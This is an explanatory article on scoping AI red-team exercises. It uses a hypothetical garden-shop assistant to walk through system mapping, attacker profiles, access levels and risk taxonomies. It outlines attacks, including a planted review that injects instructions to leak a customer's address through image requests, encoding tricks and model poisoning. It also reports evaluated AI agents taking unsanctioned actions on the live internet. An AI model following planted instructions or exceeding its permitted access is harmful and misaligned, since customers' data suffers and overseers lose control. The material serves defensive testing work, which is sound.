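# Risk Identification and Attack Taxonomies in Scoping AI Red-Team Exercises

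## What scoping a red-team exercise means

AI red teaming means testing an AI system by trying to make it fail in the ways an attacker or a careless user would. The name comes from cybersecurity, where a red team plays the adversary so that defenders learn which of their protections work. Scoping means deciding, before the test begins, what the team will attack, whose role it will play, what access it will have and what the test is for.

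Official definitions of AI red-teaming are short and broad. The glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often under controlled conditions and with the developers' cooperation. The *Glossary of Terms* from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, adds examples of flaws, such as harmful or discriminatory output, unforeseen behaviour, and ways the system could be misused.

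Sources agree on little beyond that. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, calls the practice a third-party evaluation, while NIST describes developers as taking part. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, objects to the popular picture of red teaming as typing clever prompts into a chatbot, which a public contest at the DEF CON hacker conference encouraged. That picture omits part of what the term meant in cybersecurity and excludes AI systems that don't take text. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), the field has no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of an exercise, which feeds the suspicion that some exercises are mostly for show. Readers therefore learn very little from a company's statement that it red-teamed a product unless they also know the scope.

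### Penetration tests and benchmarks

Suppose a garden-supplies shop puts an assistant on its website. It can answer questions about products, look up product pages and customer reviews, see the logged-in customer's address and orders, and issue refunds.

In a penetration test, by one of the definitions in NIST's *penetration testing*, assessors work under set constraints and try to get around or defeat a system's security features. At the garden shop, they might try to break the login or reach the order database. They would have no reason to ask the assistant whether two weedkillers are safe to mix. If it wrongly answers yes, somebody may get hurt even though every security feature worked. AI red teaming also covers such failures. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) write in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that traditional cyber red teams worry mainly about harm to organisations, such as lost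 money or reputation, whereas AI systems can also damage a user's mental health or help someone attack a third party.

Sinha and colleagues nonetheless want cyber and AI red teaming to merge, because an attacker takes the easiest way in, whether through the model or through ordinary code. Figures they cite from an earlier literature review show how little the two fields overlap. None of the 69 cyber red-team papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the 99 AI red-team papers reported a pre-engagement stage, when a cyber team agrees its targets and rules with the system's owner. Papers are a poor record of what working teams do, so some scoping probably goes unreported. Still, a newcomer relying on the AI red-team papers would learn about many attacks but very little about how to choose among them.

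Opponents of a merger argue that AI differs in kind from other software and needs its own disclosure centres and bug-bounty rules, and that borrowed structure would stifle a young field. This dispute matters less for scoping than it might seem, because a test of the garden shop's system is incomplete unless it covers both the refund function, which is ordinary software, and the model that calls it.

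A benchmark gives every model the same fixed set of inputs and applies the same scoring rule, so people can compare the scores. A red team changes its inputs as it learns about one particular system, and it looks for failures that nobody has yet written down. "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking" is one of eight lessons that Kumar, Zunger and colleagues (2025) drew from testing more than 100 generative AI products at Microsoft. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes automated methods that blur this distinction in practice, and cites Anthropic's view of red teaming as qualitative work that can precede automated, quantitative evaluation. A red team's finding establishes that a failure can happen in the system tested, but it can't establish that the system is worse than a competitor's unless someone ran the same attacks on both under the same conditions.

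### Why nobody can test everything

A tester cannot try every message that a chat box accepts, whereas for a web form that asks for a date of birth, they can cover the sensible inputs and most of the odd ones. The 1,000 most common English words alone can form 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, ten-word sequences, and a machine that tried a billion of them every second would need about 30 trillion years. Most of these sequences are gibberish, but a tester cannot ignore gibberish, since some known attacks disguise a request in Morse code or in Base64, a scheme for writing data as plain characters. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) lists both. Conversations with several turns multiply the number of possible inputs further. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide from a community of software-security specialists, warns that a safety constraint that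 holds on the first turn may fail by the tenth.

Trying each message once would not be enough either. A language model's output is usually partly random, so an input that fails once may succeed when repeated. Suppose an attack works 2% of the time. The probability that twenty independent attempts all fail is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, so a team that stops there would miss the problem about two times out of three. The team would need 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing that one attack succeed at least once. This is why the OWASP AI Exchange asks teams testing agents to report how often a finding reproduced, rather than a single pass or fail.

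Testers can narrow their search in ordinary software by reading the source code, but they can do this much less with models. Sinha and colleagues note that people understand models mostly from their inputs and outputs, and that models fail in ways humans do not predict. The Japan AI Safety Institute concludes that testers should focus their effort based on the actual risks in the system's field of use. It also warns that real attackers may succeed even if every attack in an exercise fails.

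*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the main aim of existing practice as a comprehensive view of a system's entire "harm surface". That is a reasonable goal to work toward, but a team can't fully reach it, because it can only cover a list of categories with a few tests in each. Two competent teams with different lists will get different findings from the same system, so choosing what to test is as much a part of the method as the attacks are.

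### The parts of an AI system

The *model* is the component that takes in text (or images, or sound) and produces an output. A developer made it by adjusting very many numbers until they fitted the *training data*, typically a huge collection of documents and examples. Anyone who can alter that data can influence the model before the shop gets it.

When a customer types a question, software around the model combines this *user input* with the *system prompt*, the operator's standing instructions, which customers do not normally see. In a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the software also looks up material that seems relevant, here product pages and reviews, and adds these *retrieved documents*. The model therefore receives the operator's rules, the customer's question and reviews written by strangers as one piece of text, and nothing guarantees that it will treat only the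 operator's part as instructions.

*Tools* are functions that the model can call, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. A model that takes actions through tools over several steps is an *agent*. *Filters* check input and output text and block what looks dangerous. *Downstream software* uses the model's output. For example, a browser displays it, a database runs a query that the model wrote, or an operating system executes a command. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) divides the testing of such systems into four areas: the model, the implementation, the infrastructure and runtime behaviour.

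The garden shop probably built very little of this itself. Many organisations rent the model from another company, and the Japan AI Safety Institute points out that a well-tested rented model does not make the system around it secure. Sinha and colleagues argue more generally that components which are safe individually can be unsafe together. They add that a team can also build a secure system from insecure components by putting proper controls around them. For example, a refund function that never pays out more than the customer spent will limit the damage, whatever amount the model passes to it.

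### From asset to test objective

Scoping uses a small set of terms, and treating them as interchangeable causes much confusion. The table illustrates each term with the same danger at the garden shop.

| Term | Meaning | At the garden shop |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Anything worth protecting | Customers' home addresses |
| Weakness | A property of the system that lets an attack or a mistake cause harm | The model may follow instructions that appear in reviews, and the chat window loads images from any website |
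| Attack surface | All the places where someone can influence or observe the system | The chat box, the reviews, suppliers' product pages, the order lookup, the displayed answers |
| Attack vector | The route and method by which an attacker exploits a weakness | A review containing instructions, which the assistant retrieves when another customer asks about the product |
| Risk scenario | A statement of where this system could fail and what damage would follow | The assistant sends a customer's address to an outsider, which endangers the customer and exposes the shop to legal claims |
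| Attack scenario | A plan of how an attacker with stated access would bring the risk scenario about | Someone with an ordinary account and no view of the system prompt posts the review, waits for a logged-in customer's question, and receives the address inside a request for an image |
| Test objective | A result the team tries to achieve, with a criterion for success and a limit on effort | On a test copy of the site, make an invented customer's address reach the team's own server at least once in 150 conversations, within two working days |

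Sources define "attack surface" differently. NIST's *attack surface* defines the term as a set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. The No Starch Press chapter *AI Threats* defines it as all the potential ways, or vectors, to compromise a system, which combines the place and the method. Separating the two is more useful in a scope because each method needs a different test. The reviews are one place, but an attacker could use them to plant instructions, spread false safety advice or overload the system with enormous posts.

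A risk scenario can arise from several different attack scenarios, and some risk scenarios need no attacker. The address leak, for example, could also result from a stolen staff password, which involves no AI. If the shop blocks the planted review, it has dealt with one attack scenario, but the risk scenario remains.

### Three sources of failure

Someone may attack the system itself, as in the planted review, where the shop and its customers are the victims. The person typing may be a victim rather than the attacker, like the customer whose address leaks in this example. A team that only types hostile messages into the chat box will miss this problem.

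A user may instead want the system's help to hurt somebody else. For example, a customer might log in normally and ask the garden assistant which products would poison a neighbour's dog. The harm would fall on someone who has never visited the site. Testers also judge severity differently in these cases. The OWASP AI Exchange tells them to ask how hard it would be to find the same dangerous content elsewhere. Sinha and colleagues add that developers who release a model for anyone to download have to account for people with full access to its workings, and cannot fix the copies already released.

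An AI system can also harm an ordinary user when there is no attacker, as with the weedkillers. Kumar and colleagues include the benign user among the people a red team should imitate, and in one of their cases they examined a chatbot's replies to a person in distress. These tests need realistic questions more than ingenious ones, and small failure rates matter because there are so many ordinary users. If the assistant gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000 and the shop has 5,000 conversations a day, it gives a customer such advice every two days on average.

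Sinha and colleagues describe an agent that acts against its developers' intentions although nobody attacked it or asked it to, and they compare it to an insider threat. This case is harder to classify, but for scoping it probably belongs with ordinary use, since a normal task can trigger it. The team should still list the agent's permissions as carefully as it would list an attacker's.

### The order of work and the people who do it

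The team maps the system, decides which risks apply to it, finds the attacks that could cause them, ranks the results, and writes test objectives for the few at the top. At the garden shop, the map shows that strangers' reviews reach the model and that the model can issue refunds. The team therefore includes fraud and loss of privacy, but excludes a leak of medical records because the shop holds none. It lists planted reviews and false refund claims as attacks, ranks an address leak above a rude answer, and writes the objective in the table. For harm without an attacker, the team skips the search for attacks and lists the ordinary situations that could cause the harm.

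Kumar and colleagues recommend starting from the possible impacts and working backwards to the attacks. A team that starts from a published list of attacks can find many that work without knowing which of them would harm anyone.

Published procedures divide the work differently. A newer OWASP manual splits a whole exercise into eight phases, and the Japan AI Safety Institute uses fifteen steps. The OWASP AI Exchange puts "Define Objectives and Scope" before understanding the system. This is mostly compatible with setting objectives after mapping the system, because "objective" can mean the sponsor's broad aims, which come early, or testable objectives, which have to wait for the map. In April 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC registered a project for a technical specification on AI red teaming, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*. Its scope includes "Identification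 of risks, applicability, objectives and attack vectors", so they too treat these choices as part of the method. In practice, a team will go through the steps more than once, since an attack that someone thinks of late may reveal a part of the system that the map left out.

Scoping needs people from several professions. Developers know how the system's parts connect. Security staff can judge whether an attack is feasible and what it would require. Domain experts recognise harm that the others would miss, such as a doctor or pharmacist for a health product, a psychologist for effects on mental health, or a chemist or virologist for weapons risks. Risk owners, the managers who answer for a loss, say how much damage the organisation could bear. The Japan AI Safety Institute wants the person who plans the attacks to be independent of the manager responsible for the system, but it also expects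 that manager to supply information and stay involved throughout. These requirements are in some tension because the people who know the system best also have a launch date to meet.

The scope tends to miss risks that nobody on the team has the background to recognize. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* reports that most AI experts fail to consider insiders as a threat and that most testing happens only in English. A garden shop with many Polish-speaking customers would want a Polish speaker on the team, and someone who knows about pesticides. The team should record whatever it still leaves out. The OWASP AI Exchange treats untested categories as findings, and the risk owner has to decide whether to launch with them untested.

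## Mapping the system and the attacker's access

A red team has to find out how the garden shop's assistant works before it can say what an attacker might do, and it can't learn that from the chat box alone. The Japan AI Safety Institute puts this work in STEP 3 of its guide (version 1.10, March 2025), before anyone writes a risk scenario.

### What the team collects first

The planner starts with a system diagram, which shows the components and the data they exchange, and a network diagram, which shows which machines can reach which others. The planner uses both to trace data into and out of each model and learn whether someone who manipulates a model's output could go on to attack the whole system. At the garden shop, the output goes to the customer's browser and the refund function, so an attacker probably could.

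A single chatbot can contain several models. One may turn the customer's question into a search query, another may write the answer, and a third may check the answer before the customer sees it. The institute has the planner classify each model separately, since they can come from different suppliers and receive different inputs.

The planner then asks what the system does with the output. Text can mislead or insult the person who reads it. Output that becomes a database query can expose or alter records, and output that the system runs as a command can do whatever the machine's permissions allow. The planner also asks what the model reads. If an assistant reads only the user's message, an attacker has few other ways to influence it, but if it searches a database or the web, it may take in text that an attacker put there.

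Another question is whether the shop trains the model on users' conversations. If it does, anyone with an account can influence later versions of the model. That includes the red team, whose attack messages would end up in the training data unless someone removed them.

The team records the supplier, version and privileges of each of the plug-ins, the add-on components that provide the model's tools. The refund plug-in needs access only to the logged-in customer's orders. If a developer connected it through an administrator's account, a manipulated call might refund anybody's order. The system diagram would look the same in both cases, so the team has to ask which permissions the plug-in has.

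The team also lists the existing defences, such as filters or a second model that censors the first. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends trying each defence under normal conditions before attacking it, so the team can tell whether the attack broke the defence or it never worked.

The institute's list also includes the system prompt, any fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on specialised data), the results of earlier red teaming by other organisations, and rate limits, which cap how many requests a user may send in a given period. Rate limits slow testers as well as attackers. If the shop's vendor allows 500 messages a day and a planned attack takes ten, the team can make 50 attempts a day. It would need three days to make the 149 attempts required for an attack with a 2% success rate. Twenty such attacks would take two months.

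### Trust boundaries and forgotten inputs

A trust boundary is a line on the diagram where data or requests pass between parts of the system with different levels of trust. In the worked example from No Starch Press, the user's browser is a low-trust zone because anyone may control it. The interface that checks logins and passes requests on is a medium-trust zone. The databases and the model form a high-trust zone, where the owner can reasonably assume the data is accurate.

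This last assumption fails at the garden shop. Strangers wrote the reviews in the shop's own database, so a diagram that assigns trust by location would put the planted review in the safest zone. It is better to assign trust by who can write the data, which the planner can work out by tracing every arrow that ends at a model back to a person or an organisation.

The order lookup could pass outsiders' text to the model, though the shop's developers may not think of it as an outside input because it only returns the shop's own records. If an order record includes a delivery status with a free-text note that the courier's drivers type, the courier company can put text in front of the model, and so can anyone who breaks into the courier's system. Following the arrows forwards from the model also reveals ways out, such as the image requests in the planted-review attack, which would hardly appear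 in a list of the assistant's features.

Some access boundaries separate records within a single database. In a test from the OWASP AI Exchange, testers query the search index directly with different users' credentials to check that it returns only what each user may read. If it returns another customer's record, the system fails even if the model does not repeat the contents, because the data has already crossed the boundary. When several agents work together, the messages between them also belong on the list of inputs.

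A second No Starch Press diagram includes development. Engineers train a model in a low-trust experimental environment, using third-party libraries, and then move the finished model file into production. Someone who tampers with the file before the move can therefore affect the production system without having access to it.

### Where each component came from

How the team can test a component depends largely on where it came from. In the table, *weights* are the numbers that training adjusted, and *gradients* measure how a small change to a weight or an input would change the output. Black-box testing uses only inputs and outputs, while white-box testing also uses knowledge of the component's internals.

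| Origin | What the team can usually obtain | Possible tests | Query volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial service, reached through the vendor's API | Inputs, outputs and limited logs; training data and defences usually unknown | Black-box only | Vendor's terms may cap it; the team must avoid overload attacks, which could affect other customers |
| Open-source software that the organisation runs itself | Code, logs, system prompt and defences; for a model, also weights, gradients and confidence scores | Black-box and white-box | No vendor's cap; overload tests possible if nobody else uses the system |
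| Built in-house | The same, and normally the training data and design records | Black-box and white-box | As for self-run open-source software |

The Japan AI Safety Institute expects vendors of current commercial models to have countermeasures against many known attacks. It suggests checking that these work and then concentrating on the newest methods. It is difficult to check whether a rented model leaks personal information from its training data, because the team does not know what that data contained. An organisation that customised an old version of an open-source component may lack defences against recent attacks.

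Most systems mix these origins. If the garden shop rents its model, uses open-source search software and wrote the refund function itself, the team can read the refund code but can only send messages to the model. The institute therefore recommends choosing the type of test for each component separately, so one exercise may combine black-box and white-box tests.

The team can learn some of this from a bill of materials for AI, a structured inventory of a system's components, their suppliers and their dependencies. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of what such an inventory should contain. An ordinary software inventory would name the shop's web server and code libraries. The G7 list adds the model's version, the earlier model it derives from, the origin of the datasets, the outside services that exchange data with the system, and the security controls in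 place. Linked documentation can also show whether anyone uses customers' data to improve the model.

Another entry is a *hash*, a short code computed from the model file. The code changes if anyone alters the file, so the team can use it to confirm that the model it tested is the one the organisation later runs. The shop has no file for a rented model, and the G7 agencies tell authors to enter "unknown" in that case. The team should at least record the version and date of its tests, since the vendor might change the model afterwards.

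A bill of materials does not replace the diagrams. The agencies considered adding an entry for how much a system decides on its own, but left it out. A complete inventory might therefore list the refund function but not whether it can pay customers without human approval.

### How much the testers can see

People define black-box and white-box testing fairly consistently, but they disagree about *grey-box* testing, which lies between them. The Japan AI Safety Institute's guide defines it as testing with partial knowledge of the system and treats it as a special case of white-box testing. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for limited access to a model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026)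 instead defines grey-box access as having the logs, prompts, document stores and records of tool calls, but not the model's weights or training data. Its typical example is a company that deploys someone else's model.

The garden shop is such a company. Its staff have grey-box access by the forensic definition, but Charnock and colleagues would call their access to the model black-box. A scope should therefore list what the testers will receive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds an "outside-the-box" category for access to source code, training data and internal test results, which is separate from access to the model's internals.

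Deeper access can save a lot of work. If a model gives a particular forbidden reply with a probability of 0.1%, a black-box tester would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. A tester who can read the model's word probabilities can calculate the reply's probability directly. With gradients, a tester can also compute which changes to an input make that reply more likely, instead of guessing. Charnock and colleagues report that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger.

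However, more access helps with some questions more than others. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their size, their number of queries and how much of the audited model they could see. More queries and larger auditors helped more than access to internals in estimating whether a classifier treated two groups differently. Access to internals was decisive in detecting that a developer had reported the model's response to a different input. For detecting lies by four language models, the first internal layer that the auditor could read mattered most, and more access did not always improve the result on unfamiliar types of lie.

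These were simulated audits rather than attacks, and better auditing methods might do more with the same access. Still, the results suggest that a team should ask for the access its question requires. If a vendor refuses to show a model's internals, a higher query limit may make up for some of the loss.

Time also limits what outside evaluators can test. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, while under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. They argue that with three weeks or less, testers usually can't design new tests or repeat the ones that failed, so they mainly find obvious weaknesses.

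The main argument for black-box testing is realism, since most outsiders start with no inside knowledge, but a real attacker may have months and may have worked for the shop. A team with two weeks can partly compensate by reading the system prompt and filter rules to find a weakness quickly, then checking whether someone without that knowledge could exploit it. Without this check, the team may report that any customer could carry out an attack that only an insider could.

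### Where to run the attacks

*Production* is the live system, *staging* is a copy for testing under similar conditions, and *development* is where engineers build the system. Production gives the most realistic results because it has the real filters, permissions and data. But a heavy test there can slow the service for real customers, and a model that learns from conversations can learn from the attacks. The Japan AI Safety Institute tells teams to find out beforehand how far they could restore the system to its earlier state.

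Tests can also flood the security staff with alerts. The institute lets teams ask for some monitoring to be switched off during the exercise, but then the exercise can't show whether the staff would have noticed a real attack.

Testing on a staging copy protects customers but may hide failures. If developers wrote all the reviews on the garden shop's test site, the reviews won't contain planted instructions unless the team adds some. The copy may also have an older model or fewer permissions. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing with the same model version, prompts, tools and settings as production, and through the system's normal interface so that the test includes its filters. A development environment is convenient for white-box work on single components, but testing an unfinished system reveals less about how the finished one will behave.

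The team should also map whichever environment it chooses. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 cyber evaluation that the institute, a British government body, ran with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. The institute's technical report, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), records 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 evaluation attempts. The agents targeted real people and organisations without success, and the institute knows of no resulting harm. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the institute had provided internet access deliberately, but that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do there.

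Access can also be accidental. Anthropic found four incidents in which the instructions for its model Claude described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. A team should therefore test its environment's outgoing connections before it starts, rather than rely on the description. At the garden shop, it would also check that the staging copy doesn't hold the live password for the payment provider, because a successful refund attack would then move real money.

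### Describing the attacker

"A hacker" is too vague to test. A useful profile states the attacker's position, access point, knowledge and query budget, meaning how many attempts they can make. NIST's attack taxonomy also uses the attacker's knowledge to classify attacks. For the garden shop, the profiles might look like this:

| Position | Access point | Knowledge | Query budget |
|---|---|---|---|
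| Outsider | The chat box before login | What the public site shows | The limit for visitors without an account |
| Customer | The chat box after login, and reviews | Also their own order data and how the assistant responds to it | The limit per account, multiplied by the number of accounts |
| Employee | Staff tools and the internal network | Perhaps the system prompt, filter rules and logs | Often high, though logs may record each attempt |
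| Supplier | Product descriptions, courier notes or software updates | Their own component, and perhaps little else | Perhaps a single planted text, with no view of the result |

The number of queries available to an attacker can change a conclusion about risk. If each account is limited to 50 conversations a day, an attacker with 100 accounts can hold 5,000, and an attack that works once in 1,000 attempts would succeed about five times a day. A supplier who plants text without seeing the result needs a more reliable attack.

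An attacker's position does not always match their knowledge of the system. The Japan AI Safety Institute points out that an insider may pose as an external attacker. This justifies giving testers inside knowledge even when they attack over the internet. An outsider who has broken through the firewall may also attack from within the office network. At the planning stage, the institute asks only for a list of possible attackers and access points, because the choice among them depends on the attack scenario.

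Attacker profiles are more useful when they include a motive and a victim. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety Detailed Explanation Document* (2025) gives examples for a chatbot that answers employees' questions from company documents. Its attackers include staff who are about to leave, managers curious about other departments, and employees who deliberately register false documents. The possible victims include human-resources staff and new recruits who depend on the chatbot's answers. The guide also describes a risk scenario without an attacker, in which an administrator uploads a document that users should not see and the chatbot shows it to them.

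## Deciding which risks apply

After mapping the system, the garden shop's team can think of far more harms than it has time to test. It shortens the list by checking each harm against the map and setting aside those that can't occur in this system or would do little damage. People tend to think first of the risks their own profession deals with, so it helps to start with a list someone else wrote.

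### Three starting lists

The Japan AI Safety Institute requires a team's risk scenarios to cover seven "evaluation perspectives": toxic output, misinformation and manipulation, fairness and inclusion, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security, and robustness (roughly, whether the system still behaves properly when its input is unusual). The planner decides how much each one matters. For example, a system doesn't need a high level of privacy protection if it handles no personal data and its model wasn't trained on any.

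The generative AI profile of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (AI 600-1, 2024) defines twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. The last column of the table gives a first judgement for the garden shop.

| NIST's risk | Meaning | At the garden shop |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Possible, since the rented model may have such knowledge; the shop relies mainly on the supplier's tests |
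| Confabulation | False statements made with confidence | Yes: wrong advice on mixing products |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Includes encouragement of self-harm or crime | Yes: questions about poisoning, customers in distress |
| Data privacy | Leaks or unauthorised use of personal data | Yes: addresses and orders |
| Environmental impacts | Damage from the computing resources that AI uses | Real, but attacking the assistant would not measure it |
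| Harmful bias or homogenization | Worse results for some groups or languages, or outputs that are too alike | Yes: safety advice in Polish |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance, emotional entanglement or undue aversion | Yes: customers who trust the assistant over the label |
| Information integrity | Easier production and spread of misleading content | Partly: the assistant may repeat fake reviews as fact |
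| Information security | Easier cyberattacks and a larger attack surface | Yes: refunds and the order lookup |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works, exposure of trade secrets | Low, unless the assistant can read suppliers' price lists |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Abusive sexual imagery, including of children | No: the assistant produces only text |
| Value chain and component integration | Third-party components that nobody vetted or can trace | Yes: the rented model and the search software |

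Only two of the twelve categories can be ruled out. The categories are broad enough to fit almost any generative system, so they mostly help a team decide where to look. The team shortens the list by asking what could go wrong within each category in this particular system. The categories also overlap, because NIST named some after an outcome and others after the source of the harm or the thing at risk. The planted review that leaks an address, for example, belongs under both data privacy and information security.

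NIST included only risks for which it saw evidence in July 2024, and left out speculative ones that more advanced systems might bring. This probably explains why none of its twelve risks is about people losing control of an AI system. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) does include loss of control, as one of four systemic risks that every developer following its safety and security chapter must assess. The others are help with CBRN attacks, large-scale cyberattacks, and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

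These four risks are a minimum. Signatories also compile a wider list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They keep a risk and write scenarios for it if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Bad weedkiller advice from one shop would not qualify, even if it seriously hurt a customer. The chapter applies to developers of the most advanced models and doesn't cover the systems that other companies build with them.

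A list can also change for political reasons. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the parent framework, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), and NIST is now revising it. A customer who gets worse safety advice in Polish faces the same danger whatever the next edition contains. A team should therefore record which edition it used and compare that edition with another publisher's list.

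### The EU code's legal status

The code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act, on which it is based, is binding. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that developers can use the code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, though Samwald and colleagues state that following it is not conclusive evidence. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

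The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For models already on the market when the rules began to apply in August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

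*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 for more information about recent safety incidents. It also summarises an open letter whose signatories say that AI systems attacked European IT systems that year in loss-of-control incidents. A team that runs capable agents and relies only on NIST's 2024 list would leave out the risk of loss of control.

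The garden shop has no duties under the code because it doesn't develop a model, but it can still use the code when choosing a supplier. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, developers commit to publishing shortened versions of their risk reports where necessary. The shop could ask for one of these.

### The OWASP AI Exchange's decision tree

A team can use a decision tree to turn the system map into a list of threats. In the OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, the team answers questions about how the system works, and each answer adds or removes threats. The team then considers how much harm each remaining threat could do in this system, and drops those that don't need treatment.

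| Question | Threats that the answer adds | Garden shop's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model generative? | Yes: direct prompt injection by users, and indirect prompt injection if the system puts untrusted text in the input | Yes, and reviews are untrusted text |
| Who trains or fine-tunes the model? | Supplier: a model that someone poisoned before delivery. The organisation itself: poisoning during development, leaks of sensitive training data, theft of a valuable model | Supplier |
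| Who hosts the model? | The organisation itself: tampering with the running model. Supplier: the same threat, but the supplier has to prevent it | Supplier |
| Does the system add retrieved documents, stored memory or a system prompt to the input? | Yes: manipulation of this added text, and leaks from wherever the system stores it | Yes |
| Does the model classify things, such as spam or fraud? | Yes: evasion, meaning input that someone crafted to cause a wrong decision | No |
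| Is the input data sensitive? | Yes: leaks of the input, for example from the supplier's logs | Yes: addresses |
| Does the model produce text? | Yes: output that contains malicious code, which a browser may run | Yes |
| Can outputs trigger actions? | Yes: usually no new threat, but more damage from the existing ones | Yes: refunds |

Overload applies to every system, because anyone who can use a model can overuse it.

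The first question matters because generative models can follow instructions. An attacker can't give instructions to a camera that sorts tomatoes by ripeness, although painting a green tomato red might fool it. Even for a generative model, direct prompt injection needs to be addressed only if the output could do harm. If a user works hard to get an offensive reply and nobody else sees it, the organisation may decide this is not a problem.

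The garden shop avoids many threats by renting its model, since it has no training database for an attacker to break into and no model file to steal. If the shop fine-tuned a model on old customer emails, several of these threats would apply. The model might repeat the emails, or an attacker might reconstruct them from its answers or steal the engineers' copy. An attacker might also find out whether a particular person's emails were in the training data, which matters only if that fact is sensitive. The OWASP AI Exchange gives the example of a model trained on criminals' histories, where being in the data reveals that a person has a criminal record.

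The shop still faces the threat of poisoning if it rents a model, because an attacker could tamper with the model at the supplier. The shop can ask the supplier how it prevents this. If the supplier won't explain, the shop has to accept the risk, add protections of its own or find another supplier.

Retrieval brings back some of the threats that renting removed. The OWASP AI Exchange advises teams to treat retrieved documents like training data when they look for leaks. It also adds questions for systems that use these documents, including whether deleting a document also deletes its copies. If a customer removes a review that mentions her street, the search index may keep its own copy, and the assistant may go on quoting it. Another question is what happens when a component fails. If the software still answers when a permission check crashes, an attacker who can cause the crash can bypass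 the check.

When outputs trigger actions, the team also checks for the "lethal trifecta", three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the attacker's text reaches the model, the model can read sensitive data, and the system can send data out. The garden shop meets all three through its reviews, its customers' addresses and the images the chat window loads. If the shop blocked outside images and data had no other way out, a planted review could no longer send an address to the attacker.

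For a system where data leaks are the only concern, the OWASP AI Exchange would then classify indirect prompt injection as theoretical and leave it untreated. The garden shop can't leave it untreated, because a planted review could still trigger a refund or make the assistant recommend a dangerous dose. A team should rule out a threat only after checking it against every harm on its list.

The tree covers only attacks. The OWASP AI Exchange deliberately excludes ordinary errors and bias, so the tree will not identify the risk of wrong weedkiller advice that no attacker caused. The tree also depends on correct answers. A developer who forgets that an order-tracking assistant reads couriers' notes may answer that it reads no untrusted text, which would wrongly rule out indirect prompt injection.

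### Usage patterns and the risk-scenario workshop

The Japan AI Safety Institute sorts similar facts into three *usage patterns*: what the system does with the model's output, what the model reads, and how developers train the model. Its tables pair each pattern with each of the seven perspectives, and the planner considers risk scenarios for each of the 21 resulting boxes.

The guide fills in three boxes as examples. In the box for output and security, the system runs code that the model wrote. In the box for reading and privacy, an assistant with access to internal documents shows one member's confidential information to another. In the box for training and fairness, biased training data leads to unfair answers about certain groups. A grid is useful mainly because people notice an empty box. The garden shop's team would think of reading and privacy without help, but someone might check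 whether the Polish product pages include all the safety warnings only after seeing the box for reading and fairness.

The team writes its scenarios in STEP 6 of the guide. The planner starts from the system map and identifies which data needs protection and how much each perspective matters. People with different expertise then meet to build the scenarios. The guide's example is a model that writes operating-system commands, such as instructions to delete a file or stop a program. An administrator might ask such a system to free disk space, and the model would write the commands for another program to run.

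The attack planner explains to the others that a malicious prompt could make the model write any command. Data scientists and security staff then assess whether the attack is feasible, what it would require and how far the damage could spread. In the guide's example, they worry that an attacker could easily destroy or shut down the whole system. The manager responsible for the system, AI experts and the risk management department then work out what this would mean for the business: lost sales and opportunities, damage to its reputation, a lower share price and shareholder lawsuits. The example also includes an estimate of the damage in money.

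For this scenario to occur, the malicious prompt has to get through any input filter, the model has to write the harmful command, and the system has to run it. If the program accepts only five harmless commands, the attack fails at the last stage. The garden shop can exclude the scenario because nothing there runs commands from the model. But its refund function works in a similar way, with the model supplying an amount and ordinary software paying it, so the team can adapt the scenario to refunds.

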